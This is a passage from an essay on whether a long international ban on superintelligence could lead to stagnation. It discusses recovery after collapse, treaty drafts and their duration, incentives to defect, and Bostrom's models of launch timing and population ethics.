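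A collapse would also be evidence that industrial civilization is dangerous, so people who had just rebuilt would have good reason to expect a higher risk of collapse than people do now. In an example from MacAskill, someone thinks there is a 90 percent probability that the risk of collapse is 1 percent per century and a 10 percent probability that it is 40 percent, which makes the overall chance about 5 percent. If civilization does collapse, the higher estimate becomes much more likely to be correct, and the chance of a second collapse in the century after recovery rises to about 33 percent.

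### Preparing for recovery in advance

Recovery is one of the few problems of a stagnant civilization where a modest amount of money might make a real difference. When the chance of extinction before recovery is small, it is roughly proportional to the time recovery takes. In the pessimistic case, cutting that time from 33,000 years to 16,500 would lower the chance from 3.7 to 1.9 percent.

A better manual is probably the cheapest step. *The Knowledge* has only 300 pages, and Dartnell reduced all of mathematics to a footnote. He would like a much larger version, with different starting points for survivors who had lost more or less. It could draw on existing archives about simple technology for poor countries. He downloaded about 10 gigabytes of this material and found 80 percent useless and around 5 percent superb. A team of 50 people could probably write such a manual in five years for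 less than $50 million.

After the Second World War, James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked the university's chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, how to preserve the record of civilization in case of nuclear war. Metcalf drew up a plan to microfilm 500,000 volumes, about 250 million pages. They dropped the plan because they feared that news of it would cause panic and thought that books in university towns would probably survive anyway. The Long Now Foundation has since begun its own collection, the Manual for Civilization.

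Nobody will know how well such instructions work until people try to follow them. The Future Fund, a charitable fund that closed in 2022, wanted to pay for drills in which people would try to rebuild key technologies with only the tools and knowledge survivors would have. Dartnell thinks the idea is valuable but hard to test fully, because a real society takes thousands of people and recovery takes generations. Drills on single steps, such as making steel from scrap and charcoal, would be much easier to run.

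Many farmers plant hybrid crops, which yield well but whose seeds do not reliably produce the same quality of plant, so they buy new seed every year. Dartnell suggests stocking granaries with older varieties that farmers can replant. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Arctic stores more than a million samples, but survivors in Africa or South America could hardly reach it. Dartnell also proposes depots of tools that a village could repair. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, would require tractors and other essential machines to work without an internet connection.

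Refuges are more controversial. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island nations in 2022 and found that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu had the best chance of feeding their people after a nuclear winter. Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that purpose-built shelters would add little, because submarines, government bunkers and isolated peoples already protect some people from most disasters. Helping a large island keep a working economy seems more useful for recovery than building a bunker, since a few hundred people could repopulate the Earth but could not keep its industries running.

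Creating a fuel reserve would mean deliberately leaving some surface coal in the ground. The world used 44 exajoules between 1800 and 1850, equivalent to roughly 2.2 billion tons of Wyoming coal, which would sell for about $33 billion at $15 a ton. The right to leave it unmined should cost far less, because most of the price pays for mining. Several smaller reserves on different continents would be more useful than one large one, and future governments would have to resist selling them.

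None of these preparations requires superintelligence. Language models could sort technical archives, translate a manual into hundreds of languages and find missing steps, while people tested the results in workshops. A small model on a laptop with a solar panel could answer survivors' questions, but the hardware would probably fail within a decade or two, so the manual should also exist on paper.

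Superintelligence might still improve the odds in ways that tools could not. If it ran mines, factories and power stations without human workers, industry could continue after a pandemic that killed nearly everyone. But that would help only if the machines survived the disaster and went on serving the survivors. A nuclear war would destroy automated factories as easily as any others, and the survivors would still need seeds, coal and books to rebuild.

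## How long a restriction would last and what it would cost

A ban on superintelligence that lasted a few decades would do little of the harm the objection predicts, because the effects of population decline build up over generations. The objection is therefore serious only if the ban would last for centuries.

### What the treaty drafts say about duration

Yudkowsky and Soares published a draft treaty on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, they call it an illustrative example and say they are not experts in international law. *Article XV* gives the treaty unlimited duration, but the *Preamble* refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", and Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build it eventually. Their main concern is alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals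 its makers intend. They write in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that alignment looks solvable, but far beyond today's researchers. They would first shut down the AI companies, then give cognitively enhanced researchers years or decades to work on the problem. They are unsure whether this would succeed and want to try other approaches too.

A second draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect a halt of "potentially decades". They suggest several conditions for lifting it:

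- researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years and agree on which methods work;
- governments have strong controls against misuse;
- a globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution.

Governments might add further conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. None of these has a deadline, and people could argue about each indefinitely.

The agreement would be hard to relax. According to the institute's 2026 summary, the members would hold a review conference every three years, but an amendment would need the consensus of an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep the restrictions in place. Either could also withdraw on 12 months' notice, though the other members could use that year to ensure that the departing country kept no means of building superintelligence.

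### How a pause could harden into a permanent ban

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worries that a moratorium presented as temporary could become a "de facto permaban", or that governments could keep extending it forever without formally making it permanent.

One reason a temporary restriction on superintelligence might outlast its planned end is that people dread immediate consequences far more than distant ones. A society that has set a launch date could postpone it when the day arrives, and then do so again when the new date comes.

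The other route to indefinite delay requires no inconsistency. Healthy people who are not yet old have time to wait for a safer launch, so a generation of such leaders might reasonably prefer a delay of several decades. By the end of that delay, a new generation of healthy leaders has taken over and has its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement unless a single dominant actor or an international body controlled the timing.

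He compares three kinds of pause, and the danger of permanence grows with the number of developers each one binds.

| Kind of pause | What would end it | Danger that it becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company delays its own launch | A competitor catches up, probably within months | Low |
| A government imposes a moratorium | A political decision | Higher, especially if a mass movement has stigmatized superintelligence |
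| Governments agree on a prohibition and enforce it tightly | A joint decision by the governments that enforce it | Highest, because nobody could continue the work elsewhere |

The Statement on Superintelligence and both treaty drafts call for something like the third kind. Their supporters accept that danger because they consider the shorter pauses useless. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

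Bostrom's second mechanism may weaken in a shrinking society. He finds that old and sick people gain most from an early launch, because they are least likely to live long enough to benefit from a later one. A shrinking population is an older one, so its voters might grow less patient with a ban, unless they cared more about the risk to their grandchildren.

### Incentives to defect

For as long as a ban lasted, each country could gain an advantage by continuing development in secret and would suspect the others of doing so, even if all of them preferred that nobody built a dangerous superintelligence. Scher and colleagues identify covert state projects and countries outside the agreement as the main threats to it. They add that leaders might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project elsewhere and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

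Cheaper computing would make cheating easier over time. Scher and colleagues would place any cluster of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, under international monitoring. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability to a third each year. An H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, according to the institute's summary. At that pace, a home computer could match today's 16-chip cluster within about five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. Their agreement would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms and more efficient AI chips, and they expect that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for that work.

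If algorithms improved by only 3 percent a year, a home computer would match the cluster after 130 to 170 years. To last 300 years, a ban would therefore have to nearly stop progress in a whole branch of computer science.

This makes a ban less likely to last long enough to cause stagnation, as long as the rest of science thrives. But if research slowed everywhere because there were fewer researchers, the ban would become easier to enforce. A permanent ban and a stagnant society could therefore reinforce each other, which makes the objection's scenario more coherent than it may look.

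Past treaties offer some evidence of how long a ban on superintelligence might last. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2019. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, is still in force, but Italy and Iraq both broke it. Neither violation ended the Protocol, whereas one successful secret project could permanently end a ban on superintelligence. A ban with a 1 percent chance of failing or ending each year has an 8 percent chance of lasting 250 years. If the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, the ban has a 78 percent chance of lasting that long.

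If a ban collapsed after 40 years, the world would avoid stagnation, but the first superintelligence might then come from whoever had evaded the ban most successfully. Bostrom also warns that if chips and algorithms improved during a pause, progress after it ended could be explosive and harder to control.

### Could a shrinking society change its mind?

The ability to reverse a ban would fade slowly, since the population would probably take centuries to become too small to make advanced chips. How quickly a ban could be reversed also depends on its terms. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their chips in monitored facilities. They considered a stricter version that decommissioned the chips and the industry that makes them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. *Article XV* in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft would require any country that withdrew to hand over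 its chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. That would deter cheating, but it would also slow a country that wanted to change course alone. Members could keep their equipment if they all agreed to end the ban together.

Expertise would disappear sooner than equipment. People with experience of training the largest models would retire within about 40 years, and the research restrictions would prevent most of them from teaching successors. Published papers and stored models would survive, so later researchers would not start from nothing, though they might spend years recovering unwritten skills.

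Lifting a ban would still be much quicker than reversing population decline. A higher birth rate adds no researchers for more than 20 years, and in Jones's planner's trap, a government that waits too long no longer finds it worthwhile to raise the birth rate. Superintelligence, if it worked as its supporters hope, could replace the missing researchers almost at once, however small the population had become. A society could therefore keep the ban for a century, watch births and research, and still have time to decide whether to lift it.

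Safety work may be harder to postpone. If few people worked on alignment during the century, the society would face much the same risk as today, with fewer experts to judge it. A frightened society in visible decline might also launch a system it would have rejected earlier. The option to reverse a ban is therefore worth most if the society funds alignment research throughout.

### What delay costs future generations

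In 2003, Bostrom estimated that the stars of our local supercluster could support 10^23 biological humans, so every second of delay in settling them loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. He still concluded that someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible over the whole future should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

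By the same arithmetic, a ban of 1,000 years would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million. But this holds only if the ban ends and humanity survives it. At a yearly risk of 0.01 percent, the chance of a catastrophe over 1,000 years is about 10 percent, and that risk matters far more than the delay.

Bostrom summarizes a 2021 model by Binder that weighs these two risks. In the model, humanity should wait as long as a year of safety research raises its chances of survival by more than a year of background danger lowers them. Suppose superintelligence has a probability *p* of causing extinction, *p* falls at a steady rate *r*, and a safe launch would end a background hazard of *h* a year. The best time to launch is when *p* has fallen to *h*/(*r* + *h*).

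Suppose also that a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk. The last two columns of the table show how long it would be best to wait under Binder's model. The column for people alive today uses the simplest timing formula from Bostrom's 2026 paper, which counts only their life expectancy.

| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for long-run survival, hazard of 0.1% a year | The same, hazard of 0.01% a year |
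|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years | 390 years |
| 5% | 9 years | 64 years | 108 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 38 years | 59 years |

On the longtermist view, a ban of several centuries makes sense only if safety improves very slowly, as it might in a society with fewer and fewer researchers. The model also assumes that people can still build superintelligence when the wait is over. If they lost the ability after 300 years, a planned 390-year wait would become permanent.

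Someone with these values should therefore compare the danger of launching now with the danger that a ban ends in permanent stagnation or collapse. Suppose a launch today has a 25 percent chance of destroying humanity's future and a launch after a long ban has a 5 percent chance. The ban is the better choice unless it has more than a 21 percent chance of ending in stagnation or collapse. Most of the disagreement is about these three numbers, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate any of them.

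### What delay costs people alive today

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes the standpoint of people who already exist, and reaches a very different answer. About 170,000 people die every day. If nobody ever builds superintelligence, he assumes that people alive today have 40 more years to live on average. If it goes well, he expects it to provide medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. That implies an average of about 1,400 more years. An immediate launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone gives a longer expected life than never launching if:

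(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

The result depends on aging, not stagnation. Bostrom's model does not include research output or birth rates, so it would give the same 97 percent even if the economy grew quickly under a ban. If superintelligence did less for medicine and added only 20 years to people's lives, they should accept a risk of no more than 33 percent.

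Bostrom's main analysis, of when to launch, is much more cautious than one would expect from the 97 percent figure. Delay lets researchers make the system safer, but some people die in the meantime. He finds that long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. He often recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, during which researchers can study the finished system. Such a pause is far too short for a civilization's decline to matter.

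People also don't value each extra year equally. Few would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them. When Bostrom accounts for this caution, the best delays become somewhat longer, but the overall pattern remains.

Other ways of slowing aging would change the result more. Bostrom gives an example in which medicine, without superintelligence, cuts age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with fewer deaths than in 10 years at today's mortality, because the first five years count in full and the other 45 count as four and a half. By his formula, if the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a tenfold drop in mortality lengthens the best delay from 9 years to 32.

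DaystarEld, a commenter on the paper, objects that Bostrom admits life extension without superintelligence would push the best date back considerably but never estimates how likely it is. If there were a 20 percent chance that ordinary medicine would give people the same 1,400 years, their expected remaining life without superintelligence would be 312 years, and the acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 78 percent. A 50 percent chance would lower it to 49 percent. A tool-only civilization could use narrow AI to study aging, and success would also postpone population decline by centuries. But if its research stagnated before it found such treatments, Bostrom's original figures would apply.

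The paper also leaves out much of what people care about. Bostrom acknowledges that some people have preferences about future generations, but he leaves the long-term view for later work. A parent who would accept a 30 percent risk of dying to gain centuries of life might refuse a 30 percent risk of human extinction for the same gain.

### Is stagnation nearly as bad as extinction?

The Effective Altruism Forum essay that predicts perpetual stagnation also describes it as nearly as bad as extinction. Bostrom's 2003 estimate of how many people the supercluster could support shows how someone could reach that conclusion. If 10 billion people lived on Earth for another 100,000 years, with lifespans of 80 years, about 12.5 trillion people would be born. A civilization that had settled the supercluster could have 8 billion times that many people alive at once. If every worthwhile life counts equally,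 the 12.5 trillion lives are a tiny part of what humanity could achieve, so extinction would be only slightly worse than stagnation.

This reasoning applies only to stagnation that never ends. If a plateau had a 90 percent chance of being followed by new growth and eventual settlement of other stars, the expected loss would be about a tenth of the loss from extinction. The reasoning also assumes that settling other stars is possible and that ordinary tools could never achieve it, even over 100,000 years.

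*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a hostile review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, rejects the premise that a society without growth has failed. The reviewers consider "stagnation" a loaded word. Ecological economists describe a steady state as a dynamic equilibrium, in which many things change but the economy stays within its environment's limits. The reviewers also cite the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, who argue that many past societies deliberately changed their institutions or gave up farming without regressing. The reviewers want lower birth rates and defend moratoriums on dangerous technologies, including artificial general intelligence.

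The reviewers compare two worlds to show what they value. In the first, 20 billion people live at once, ruin the planet and die out. In the second, a million people live in each generation for 300,000 years, 10 billion in all. The reviewers prefer the second world and say that longtermists would have to choose the first because it contains twice as many people. Longtermists would have to do so only because the example rules out later growth in the second world. A real society of a million people might still expand one day, and by Bostrom's 2003 argument, that possibility would count for far more than the 10 billion extra lives.

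The reviewers' argument is a good reply to the claim that a comfortable plateau would be a disaster. It is a weaker reply to the rest of the objection, because a million people almost certainly could not maintain modern medicine or industry. It also doesn't address the danger to a society that kept its nuclear weapons while its defenses stopped improving. Someone who wants humanity to last for 300,000 years has as much reason as any longtermist to fear an unrecoverable collapse.

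Another reply comes from population ethics. The reviewers deny that failing to create happy people is as bad as killing them. If people who never exist lose nothing, a population decline over centuries harms almost nobody as long as those alive live well, and leaving the stars unsettled is no loss. Kevin Kuruc's calculation that people in a shrinking world could live as well as those in a larger one supports this view. But a ban would still deprive people who already exist of whatever superintelligence might have done for them, which is the loss Bostrom's 2026 paper measures.

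The two moral views therefore lead to different objections to a ban. Longtermists who count possible people can accept centuries of delay but not a permanent ban. For people who count only those who already exist, it doesn't matter whether the ban is permanent, but even a few decades of delay may be a serious loss. A collapse that killed billions would be terrible on both views. On the second, it would be bad because of the deaths and the survivors' suffering, and it would matter much less whether their distant descendants rebuilt.
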